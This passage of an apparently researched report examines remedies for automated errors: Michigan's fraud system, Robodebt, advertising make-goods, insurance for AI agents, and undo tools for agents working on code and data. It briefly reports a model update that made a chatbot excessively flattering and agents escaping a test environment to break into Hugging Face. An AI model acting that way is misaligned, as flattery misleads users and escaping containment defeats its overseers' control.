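The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. Trained staff then had to review every potential fraud case, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to keep delaying collection while someone appealed. In January 2017 the governor signed a law that bars a fraud ruling unless a state worker verifies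 it, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Supporters of a right to a human decision would expect this return to human review.

It also restored a safeguard that the state had deliberately removed. One of the state's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff considered fraud findings too harsh and were reluctant to make them.

The 2017 review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, and claimants didn't have to ask for them. Compensation for the other harm came much later. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), about 3,200 people shared a $20 million settlement that won final approval in January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation. They had to submit two forms in April 2023, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023). Their shares averaged $6,250 before legal fees, and their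 lawyer said everyone would recover more than their losses. But the agency had first estimated that the computer's findings affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The judge noted that the state Supreme Court had limited whom the lawyers could represent.

The separate federal case shows why even a correlated error can be hard to litigate collectively. The court refused to let five claimants represent about 67,000 others because people had gone through the system in too many different ways. It thought a group action might suit people the software had found guilty solely because they did not return the questionnaire. But the plaintiffs who fitted that description had not listed the lawsuit in their bankruptcy papers, which exposed them to a separate defence.

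### Robodebt

Australia used a similar calculation on many more people. From about July 2015 to November 2019, its welfare department took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period and compared the result with the income people had reported each fortnight. The department claimed a debt from anyone who couldn't explain a difference. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

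The legal rate of benefit depended on what someone actually earned each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. The government eventually admitted that debts based on averaging alone had no proper legal basis. All of those debts were unlawful, so there is no need to estimate an error rate for them, although some people did owe money once staff had recalculated their income properly.

Australians could appeal their welfare debts to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases. A successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the government kept using averaging for everyone else despite the tribunal's decisions and warnings from the department's own lawyers. Firms can learn from disputes, as the recourse thesis supposes, but only if they want to.

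The first large remedy came in May 2020, when the government announced that it would refund what it had collected through averaging, working from its own records rather than relying on individual appeals. That November it settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A public inquiry later uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was, and the claimants reopened the case.

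The second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026, provides up to A$475 million more for compensation. Unlike the refunds, it required people to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave the deadline as 6 March 2026, but the judge later admitted people who registered by 15 May. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered.

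People from whom the government collected more than they owed can choose a fixed A$1,750 without producing evidence. Those who want more must document their losses. The court expected the administrator to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual assessments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Running the settlement may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 for each person who registered. A fixed payment may be too low for someone who lost her home, but it avoids spending most of the value of a small claim on assessing it.

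The judge referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to these debts, and the new settlement covers close relatives who became mentally ill as a result. He said that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it has had to return what it collected and pay or set aside another A$660 million. These costs would have been a strong reason for caution if anyone had counted them in 2015. In November 2019 the department stopped raising debts where averaged income was the only evidence. This rule was mainly about evidence, and it would have prevented most of the harm whether a person or a computer applied it.

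### Extra commercials for a missing audience

Advertising has a much better record of compensating customers without an argument. Television networks sell advertisers an audience, usually as counted by Nielsen, an independent ratings company. Suppose a car maker pays $600,000 for 20 million viewers aged 25 to 54, or $30 per thousand, and Nielsen counts only 17 million. The network owes the car maker three million viewers, worth $90,000, and runs extra commercials until it has delivered them. These commercials are called make-goods, and the car maker doesn't have to prove fault to get them.

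The extra commercials are cheap for the network as well. It loses almost nothing if they fill slots it couldn't have sold, and gives up $60,000 if it could have sold those slots for $20 per thousand viewers. Networks often keep some slots free for this purpose.

Both sides have already agreed on how to measure the audience, so resolving a dispute only requires subtracting the measured audience from the guaranteed one. They also expect to do business again, and a network that argued over $90,000 could lose a customer that spends millions every year. The advertiser usually employs an agency to compare the audience with the guarantee after each campaign. The loss from a missing audience is only financial, and more viewers can usually make up for it. The exception is a campaign tied to a date. Extra commercials in January are of little use to a toy company that missed its Christmas audience,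 so it would do better to ask for cash.

Networks gave make-goods when people still booked commercials by hand, so the remedy came before the software, as the recourse thesis predicts. However, it probably wasn't needed for automation online. Software can auction the advertising space on a web page in the fraction of a second after someone opens it. At $5 per thousand views, each view costs half a cent, so no sensible company would pay someone to check it, even if it couldn't get a refund.

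Companies that sell online advertising still give refunds for invalid traffic, meaning clicks and views that don't come from interested people. A program may click on an ad repeatedly, or a website's owner may click on ads she is paid to show. Google filters out many such clicks before it bills advertisers and credits their accounts for some that it detects later. A florist who spends $300 a month may get a credit without knowing there was a problem, and in that respect she is better off than a Marketplace patient who is denied a $300 claim.

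### When the seller keeps the count

The florist can't easily tell whether her credit is large enough, because Google decides how many clicks were invalid. Google has good reason to keep its methods secret, since fraudsters would use them to avoid detection, but it also earns money from every invalid click it misses. Advertisers sued, and in 2006 Google agreed to a settlement worth up to $90 million, including legal fees. Advertisers received Google advertising credits instead of cash.

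Facebook's video figures raised a similar problem. In 2016 the company admitted that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos, because it had divided the total viewing time by only the number of views that lasted at least three seconds. If 1,000 people start a video, and 400 leave after one second while 600 watch for ten, they watch for 6,400 seconds in total, an average of 6.4 seconds each. Dividing by 600 instead gives 10.7 seconds, about 67% too high. Facebook put the overstatement at 60% to 80%.

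Facebook said the error hadn't affected what it charged. Advertisers replied that the inflated figures had persuaded them to buy more video advertising, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $40 million without admitting wrongdoing. A make-good could not have settled this automatically, because there was no guaranteed figure to compare with the true one. In a separate case from 2018, advertisers accused Facebook of exaggerating how many people their advertisements could reach. More than six years later, its lawyers were still contesting whether the advertisers could sue as a group.

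An independent measure can be wrong too. During the pandemic, Nielsen couldn't send staff into the homes where it recorded viewing. The industry body that audits ratings found that Nielsen had undercounted viewing by adults aged 18 to 49 by 2% to 6% in February 2021. It suspended Nielsen's accreditation that September. An undercount makes networks give away commercials they don't owe. But the networks had the staff and the money to notice the problem and complain until someone investigated.

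### How much of the loss a remedy reaches

Unreported errors and failed complaints both reduce the share of losses that recourse repairs. Suppose 80% of victims learn of an error, 10% of those complain, 80% of the complaints succeed and each successful person recovers 90% of the loss. Recourse then repairs about 5.8% of losses.

If the victims bear the rest of the loss, the $2 check on a $5,000 payment would save everyone combined about $3.77 but the firm only about $0.23, so the firm would skip it. This is a serious problem for the recourse thesis, since a firm may be able to automate because its remedy works badly.

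Correcting errors in bulk largely removes the need for victims to notice and complain. The Michigan review and the Australian refunds both reached far more people than appeals had. But an organisation has to find its own error and be willing to repay the money, and in both cases people had to sue first. Advertisers rarely have to sue, because an agency checks the count and the seller wants their business next year. Welfare claimants have neither advantage, so they need someone with the means to complain for them, such as a lawyer who can represent thousands at once.

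Speed matters most when people can't absorb the loss while they wait. Michigan's agreement to delay collection during an appeal helps these people, much as American card rules let a customer withhold payment of a disputed charge. But the agreement protects only people who know they can appeal.

A regulator could protect people who don't challenge decisions by checking a random sample of unchallenged cases and requiring the organisation to rerun every case affected by a fault. This would cost much less than reviewing every decision. In Michigan, a random sample of 100 computer-made fraud findings would have included about 85 wrong ones.

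## Insurance for AI errors: what can be pooled

Refunds and settlements help only if whoever made the error can pay. A small company whose AI agent deletes a customer's records may not have $50,000 to repair the damage, even if it admits fault at once. Insurance is the usual way to cover such losses.

### What makes a loss insurable

Insurers look for losses that strike policyholders independently, so that a terrible year for one doesn't mean a terrible year for the others. They need to be able to put a figure on each loss and have enough past claims to estimate how often it happens. Policyholders must also keep some reason to be careful, since cover that removes it creates moral hazard.

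Pooling depends mainly on losses being independent. Suppose 10,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance of losing $50,000 to an agent's mistake this year, and otherwise lose $500. The expected loss is $995 per firm. A single firm's loss has a standard deviation of about $4,925, but the average loss across all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only about $49. An insurer that charges each firm $1,200 can therefore be almost certain of covering its claims.

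### One model, thousands of policyholders

Now suppose all 10,000 firms run their agents on the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update costs each firm $50,000. The expected loss per firm is still $995, but the insurer now pays out $5 million in a normal year and $500 million in a year with a faulty update.

Xu and colleagues derive the general result. Let *q* be the probability of a common failure, μ₀ the expected loss per policy in normal times and μ₁ the expected loss in a failure. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss tends to

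*q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

With these figures, that variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × $49,500², so the standard deviation stays near $4,925 however many policies the insurer sells. Another 10,000 policies at $1,200 would bring in $12 million in premiums and add $500 million to the claims in a failure year. They also prove that if the insurer's assets per policy fall short of μ₁ by any fixed margin, its chance of ruin approaches at least *q* as it sells more policies.

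This makes the cover expensive but not impossible. To be sure it can pay claims, the insurer would need to hold about $50,000 per policy. If holding that money costs 5% a year, the price rises by about $2,450, to roughly $3,450 for an expected loss of $995. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can offer the cover for less because the same money can also back hurricane policies, and the two disasters rarely happen together.

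The insurer would also have to know *q*, and nobody does.

| Yearly chance of a common failure | Expected loss per policy | Standard deviation that pooling can't remove | Chance of ten years without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $550 | $1,565 | 99% |
| 1% | $995 | $4,925 | 90% |
| 5% | $2,975 | $10,788 | 60% |

Ten years without a claim would be unsurprising in every row, so the insurer charging $1,200 couldn't tell from its own records whether it was making a good profit or losing money on every policy.

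The example is exaggerated because everyone in it uses one model. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of the market. If the policyholders were divided equally among three providers that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall to about $2,840. Many developers also keep a second provider in reserve, and providers can fix faults quickly. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering, and withdrew it about a week later.

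But some causes would affect all three providers' customers at once. A court ruling could widen the liability of every firm that uses agents, and researchers have demonstrated attacks that defeat the safeguards of many models. Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no such attack had yet led to a major loss.

### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should price the job an agent does, not the product it runs on. The same coding agent can do little harm to a test copy but a great deal to a bank's live records, so they price one customer, one task and one trace, which is the log of the agent's actions.

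1. Software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message, paying or deleting.
2. It gives the action an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. It multiplies this by a weighted sum of four other scores: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job the action came, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss.
3. It combines the average score with the scores of the worst actions and converts the result into a chance of failure.
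4. It multiplies that chance by the customer's likely loss, after applying the policy's deductible and limit.

The risk score multiplies the other factors by irreversibility, so an action that somebody can fully undo adds nothing to it. This applies the recourse thesis to insurance pricing. Some of the scores are listed below. Xu and colleagues set them by judgement and expect insurers to change them where a customer has good backups or approval steps.

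| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0 |
| Change a file that has saved earlier versions | 0.10 |
| Add to a database that can roll back | 0.20 |
| Delete something with a way to restore it | 0.70 |
| Send an email | 0.80 |
| Complete a payment | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

In the worked example, an agent corrects the way a program reads dates and then converts a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check. Most of the risk comes from the conversion, because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. Under the formula, the chance of failure is 22% and the sum at stake is $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. After a charge for extreme losses, the premium is $12,324.

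Hardly anyone would pay that to insure one job. If the company could roll the database back, so that the conversion scored 0.20 instead of 0.90, the expected loss under the same formula would fall to about $2,040. Even this seems too high, because about $1,385 of it comes from the formula's starting assumption that an agent that has only read files has a 4.7% chance of failure. The example is therefore more useful for showing what to fix than for setting a fair price.

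Xu and colleagues then simulated 25,000 jobs for four kinds of customer. A single price for everyone differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 a job, compared with $569 for a price based on the trace. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job. They would soon leave, and the insurer would have to charge the remaining, riskier customers even more.

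The $569 is less impressive than it looks because the simulation generated each job's trace from a hidden chance of failure, so the traces were bound to reveal most of the risk. On 5,000 real coding traces, the score correctly identified the riskier of two jobs only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their other main test used 1,000 real coding traces. Software applied the cost rule to each job, and sent it for review or confined it to a safe environment when that was worthwhile. The average loss in the worst 5% of jobs fell by 72%, to about $3,100, and the software stepped in on 18.8% of jobs. A cruder rule, which stepped in whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool, did so on 25.7% of jobs and left the average loss in the worst 5% at about $5,000. Better pricing alone didn't reduce the worst losses, since a premium moves a loss to the insurer without preventing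 it.

The agents' actions in this test were real, but the dollar losses came from rules Xu and colleagues wrote with public incidents in mind. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the amounts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that "closed AI-agent claim histories do not yet exist" and present the results as a way to compare policies rather than final insurance rates.

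The 18.8% figure may be the most useful one for the recourse thesis. Insurance let about four in five jobs go ahead without interference, but it worked by keeping some control over the rest.

It didn't make the insurer safe either. In the simulation, premiums covered claims in only 23.8% of runs with a moderate charge for extreme losses, and in 79.8% with a heavy charge. Real insurers also have capital and reinsurance, which the simulation leaves out. But even with the best controls, the heavy charge cut the share of simulated jobs worth insuring for customers from 79% to about 68%.

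### Why a narrow job is easier to insure

Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can cover an agent in a defined role but not a general-purpose agent. A defined role has a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of similar jobs. An agent that pays approved suppliers up to $5,000 an invoice would qualify, but an assistant that can do anything on an employee's laptop would not, because its tasks could range from booking flights to rewriting payroll software.

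Part of the reason is that the number of past jobs an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features in its pricing model. A role limits the number of features to those measured for each action multiplied by the most actions a job can take. With five features per action, the limit is 100 for jobs of up to 20 actions and 10,000 for jobs of up to 2,000, so the insurer needs about 100 times as many past jobs in the second case. If nothing limits the agent's tools or tasks, no number of past jobs is clearly enough.

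The other reason is contractual. An insurer could use software to sort a general agent's varied activity into a few categories, but the customer still wouldn't know which activities the premium covered, and a claims adjuster couldn't check why the insurer had put a job in a particular category.

The proof's most important gap is its assumption that jobs are independent, which fails when they share a model. A thousand invoice agents with the same role and model are easy to price in normal times but likely to fail together. Xu and colleagues accept this and would handle shared failures separately, with limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public fund.

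Loss data on AI may also go out of date before insurers have enough of it. Trout and colleagues expect it to lose its value within months because the technology changes so fast. They would rely more on repeated tests of the system a customer is using now, including deliberate attempts to break it. A narrow role also makes those tests easier, since testers know what the agent is supposed to do.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

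Insurers are now removing unintended cover for AI errors from their older policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, wrote exclusions for general liability cover, and these took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest excludes claims for injury, property damage and harms such as defamatory advertising that arise from generative AI. Its definition covers systems that are trained on data and can create text, images or code, so it would include most AI agents. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

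National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes "absolute" AI exclusions in some policies for company directors and for professional mistakes. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that most clients haven't checked whether such exclusions affect them. Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are adding AI exclusions faster than AI coverage. Her company sells evidence to underwriters who want to price AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem, but the filed exclusions are consistent with her claim.

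Cyber insurance has changed less. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) considers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, so it could well pay a victim's costs. But the agent operator's own cyber policy may not cover an attack on somebody else, and its cover for professional mistakes generally requires a claimant to show that the operator did something wrong.

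It isn't settled who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that a California law, AB 316, bars companies that develop or use an AI system from offering the system's autonomy as a complete defence. The law doesn't specify how to divide liability between the developer and the company using the system. Liability insurance depends on that division because it covers what the policyholder owes to other people.

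New policies cover AI explicitly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and two specialist firms, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Testudo, work with the Lloyd's of London market. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American firms, due on 1 January 2027. It could pay for misdirected transactions, the cost of correcting an agent's output and claims arising when an agent exceeds its authority.

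Small firms have the most to gain from this kind of cover because a $50,000 mistake could close one, while a large company can absorb the loss without pooling it. Testudo's chief executive says the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover that no insurer offers.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, such as a fault or an outage at the provider. On the earlier figures, this exclusion keeps the price near $500 a policy but leaves the customer to bear the other $50,000 in the year of the failure. Customers therefore lose recourse when an error is widespread, much as happens under the stock market's 30% rule.

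Enforcing the exclusion requires good records. Suppose an agent wrongly refunds $200 to each of 1,000 customers. The exclusion applies if the model invented a refund policy, but the insurer pays if an employee wrote a careless instruction. The firm may therefore want to prove that its own employee was at fault, while the insurer blames the model.

The firm and its insurer may also disagree about whether 1,000 refunds totaling $200,000 are one loss or 1,000. If the policy has a $1,000 deductible for each loss, the firm recovers $199,000 if the refunds count as one loss and nothing if they count separately. Trout and colleagues compare this to the insurance dispute after the World Trade Center attacks, when billions of dollars depended on whether the two planes counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies should state which errors count as a single loss.

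### The standard and the $200 billion estimate

AIUC also publishes a safety standard, AIUC-1, that insurers can rely on when deciding whether to cover a customer. Trout and colleagues compare it with three others and find it among the most detailed. For example, it prescribes measures against invented answers, such as citing sources to the user, while ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention them. An agent must also pass regular outside tests to keep its AIUC-1 certificate. Three of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which they disclose. They also list the standard's disadvantages, including the burden of frequent changes.

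The standard is aimed at companies that build or use agents, and it has no controls for the model and cloud providers they depend on. It may therefore reduce ordinary errors without making a failure that affects many firms at once much less likely. A certificate can also work against the customer, because if the policy requires one, the insurer may refuse a claim from a firm that has let it lapse.

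Trout and colleagues estimate that failing to insure AI properly would cost the American economy some $200 billion over ten years. The estimate is AIUC's own and starts from a forecast by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI will add 5.4%, or about $1.97 trillion, to American output over that period. The IMF's forecast depends partly on a score for how ready a country is for AI, which is 0.77 for America. AIUC assumed that poor insurance would lower the score to 0.71 and good insurance would raise it to 0.79, then scaled the forecast gain in proportion. This gave $154 billion less in the first case and $51 billion more in the second, a gap of $205 billion.

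The estimate shows how much could be at stake if insurance matters as much as AIUC supposes, but that assumption is disputed, and the calculation doesn't measure the effect of insurance. If AIUC had assumed changes half as large, the answer would have been about $100 billion.

### Whether insurers will make agents safer

Insurers have a reason to care about safety because they pay for accidents. In 1894, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that was causing fires, and its certificate became a common condition of insurance. Hindustan Times reports that AI insurers, too, often test a system in simulations before covering it, which amounts to an audit. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block their bad actions and insure the remaining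 risk.

Insurance can also make firms careless. In the earlier example of a $5,000 payment, a $2 check saved an average of $4 in losses. If an insurer covers 90% of the loss, the firm's share of that saving falls to $0.40, which is less than the check costs, so the firm drops it. The insurer then loses an extra $3.60 per payment on average. It would be better off taking $2 off the premium for a firm that keeps the check, and the firm would accept because the discount plus its $0.40 exceeds the cost of the check. This works only if the insurer can verify that the firm does the check. If it can't, a deductible helps by leaving the firm with part of each loss.

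Insurers can supervise an AI agent more easily than most things they insure, such as a homeowner's cooking, because they can read a log of what the agent did. So insurance could bring back some human review, as Britain's refund rule did.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Insurers kept their claims data to themselves, disagreed about basic definitions and competed by relaxing their requirements. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have pushed customers much earlier to require a second proof of identity at login, which might have limited the ransomware attacks that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Insurance still covers at most a tenth of all cyber losses. There is also evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information from people who might sue, which makes it harder to learn from claims.

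Insurers also have little reason to prevent losses they don't cover. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and halves a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. It reduces expected losses by $5 million overall, but it saves an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million only $25,000 in expected claims, and nothing if the policy excludes the model failure that would cause the disaster. The exclusions and low limits that make AI insurable today therefore weaken insurers' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

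Accidents may also be getting less frequent per use but more severe. AIUC's analysis of public data found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of the most advanced AI grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also see the worst cases growing more serious, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. If that continues, insurers will gather more data on small errors but have very little on the ones that could bankrupt them.

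Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest that AI developers could insure one another, as nuclear operators did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Those operators inspected each other's plants and gave discounts for good performance, and serious incidents became much rarer. Because members of such a pool share losses, each has a reason to monitor the others. But nuclear operators were insuring against accidents at separate plants, while a weakness shared by several AI models could cause losses for most of the pool at once.

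The remaining possibility is a government guarantee, which some in the industry have already requested. It would spread the loss over more people than any insurer can. But if developers paid nothing for it, taxpayers would bear the cost of errors they had no part in, and developers would have less reason to prevent those errors.

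## AI agents working on code, files and databases

The price of insuring an AI agent depends heavily on which of its actions people can undo. Programmers have spent decades building ways to undo mistakes, so code, files and databases should be the safest places for agents to work without human review.

### The undo tools software already has

Most programmers use Git, a version control system that keeps a history of a project's files by saving each set of changes as a "commit". If an agent's commit breaks a program, a programmer can return to the previous commit, or add a new one that reverses the bad change and leaves later work alone. Git restores only committed files, so it can't restore customer records that the broken program altered while it was running.

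A snapshot is a copy of a file, a disk or a whole database at one moment. It covers things that Git doesn't track, but restoring it discards every change made since. Suppose a hotel chain takes 240 bookings a day, spread evenly over 24 hours. Restoring a nightly snapshot would lose 120 bookings on average, while restoring an hourly one would lose five.

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. An agent moving 500 customers to a new table can cancel the whole move if the 300th record fails. It loses that option once the transaction commits, which may happen sooner than the agent's owner expects. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that commits each update before it returns a result to the agent, so a later rollback command could not undo the update.

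None of these tools reaches another company's systems. If an agent rents a server, the remedy is a compensating step, in this case cancelling the rental. The other company has to offer that step, the agent needs permission to use it, and the agent's owner still pays for the hours the server ran.

Waghmare and Sufi found that routine undo commands can also go wrong. When an agent made a commit during a merge, which combines different versions of a project, the documented undo command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

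### How an old copy erases newer work

Suppose an agent saves a copy of a staff handbook at 10:00, then edits the handbook and gets the refund policy wrong. At 10:30 a colleague corrects the delivery times in another paragraph. At 11:00 somebody notices the agent's mistake and restores the 10:00 copy. This fixes the refund policy but also undoes the colleague's correction, and the colleague may not find out for weeks.

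Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of restoring a file in this situation, each on four small text files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file hasn't changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| A colleague changed another paragraph | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
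| A colleague changed the same line | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept |

To undo an agent's edits, the merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. The software removes any difference between the saved copy and the agent's version, since that is the agent's work, and keeps any difference between the agent's version and the current file, since that is later work. If the agent and a person changed the same line, the software stops and a person has to decide.

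The merge worked on text files that one party edited at a time. It can't detect whether the colleague relied on the agent's mistake. If she had read the wrong refund policy and written a new paragraph explaining it to customers, the merge would remove the policy but keep her explanation.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a test comparing the two states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

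### GoEx: undo what you can, limit the rest

In 2024 Patil and colleagues proposed building these tools into the software that runs an agent's actions. Their prototype, GoEx, sits between a language model and the services it uses, and supports their preferred approach of reviewing actions after they run.

The GoEx paper points out that a program's ability to undo its actions depends on its access. A program with full control of a file system or database can restore what it changed, but one that works through a service such as Gmail can do only what Gmail allows. For email, the paper suggests that GoEx copy a message before deleting it, so that the deletion can be reversed even if Gmail offers no way to undo it.

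Saving every state of a large system takes a lot of memory and computing power, so one proposal is to save a single restore point for each group of related actions. This uses fewer resources but makes undoing less precise. If the software saves a restore point every 20 actions and the 19th goes wrong, undoing it also discards 18 good ones. A user could also ask for all-or-nothing tasks, which return the system to its starting state if any step fails.

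GoEx tries to limit the damage from actions that can't be undone. Patil and colleagues propose running the model's code in an isolated environment that contains only the files and network access it needs, and replacing real passwords in the model's instructions with placeholders. Isolation helps little when the task is to change the real system, such as the settings on someone's computer. The agent then needs permissions, and Patil and colleagues consider choosing the smallest sufficient set an open problem. A model could choose permissions for any task but might choose badly. Having people list them in advance would be safer, but they would have to do it for each kind of action.

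One proposed example of undo is deleting a message from Slack, a workplace chat service. Waghmare and Sufi would not count this as undo if the message had gone to outsiders, because deleting it doesn't make anyone forget it.

### Sorting 536 tools by what can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi examined what it would take to undo what each tool used by AI agents does. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

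| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | 333 | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | 31 | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost | 18 | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
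| Irreversible | Nothing works | 115 | Never act without a person |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (56.7%) are classed as irreversible. If irreversible means that whoever acted can't repair the damage with the access they have, the 39 hard-to-recover tools also count, and the share rises to 76%.

These numbers describe the worst that each tool can do. A tool that runs any database command is classed by its most destructive command, even if someone uses it only to correct a spelling. Specific rules can lower the class for a safer use, and an unrecognised tool normally starts in the irreversible class. This is sensible for a safety system, but it means the 56.7% is not an estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions.

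The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with help from AI. One reviewer, Sufi, checked a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. AI had proposed 139 of those ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry. Another 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class and six in a more recoverable one, so the true share of irreversible tools could be well above 56.7%. The registry had called 31 of the sampled tools restorable, but Sufi put only two in that class. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it.

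The classes didn't reduce the number of approval requests. Applied to recordings of 1,209 ordinary test runs, Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Their system stopped all 29 of the harmful actions they could trace to an attack, while the simple rule stopped 18. But stopping the extra 11 depended on treating web pages as a way for data to leak, which has little to do with whether anyone can undo an action.

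The system asks for approval before any action classed as worse than restorable, and 172 of the 203 tools that change something (85%) fall into those classes. Labelling actions therefore won't reduce review much unless more of them become restorable. In the recorded ordinary runs, automatically saving a copy of a private file before an agent added to it would have removed only one approval request.

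### Many irreversible tools, few irreversible calls

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

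Both findings can be right, because Waghmare and Sufi counted tools and Anthropic counted how often tools were used. Suppose a coding agent has ten tools, and two are irreversible because one publishes the program and the other permanently deletes data. On one job the agent reads and edits files 124 times and publishes once. A fifth of its tools are irreversible, close to the 21.5% across the whole registry, but only 0.8% of its calls are.

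Irreversible actions can be numerous even when their rate is low. Anthropic's sample contained about 8,000 irreversible calls, and at the same rate an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the loss, and one permanent deletion can do more damage than a year of bad edits.

Claude judged its own calls, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data to check its judgements. Claude judged each call using only that call's context. A command to delete a database looks the same whether or not the company has a backup, so Claude could often only guess whether the action was irreversible. Because irreversible calls are rare, small errors can greatly change the estimated rate. If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate would be 1.6%. If it found them all but wrongly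 flagged one harmless call in 200, the true rate would be about 0.3%.

The estimate that 73% of calls have a person involved is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A person involved "in some way" also may not have approved the particular call, so the figure doesn't measure human review. The data also give more weight to long jobs with many small edits, and they include security tests that Anthropic couldn't separate from real work.

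Anthropic has data on Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of their sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users had largely switched from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in.

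Programmers have excellent undo tools, so this is what the weak claim, that recourse widens the range of decisions firms automate, would predict for them. Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's larger sample. But Anthropic's explanation is that code is easy to test. A programmer who can run a program and see that it works may not care whether she could have undone it. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would need to compare how often the same users approve deletions and edits that are equally easy to check. Anthropic also sells these agents, and it uses its findings to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action.

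### Restoring the agent isn't enough

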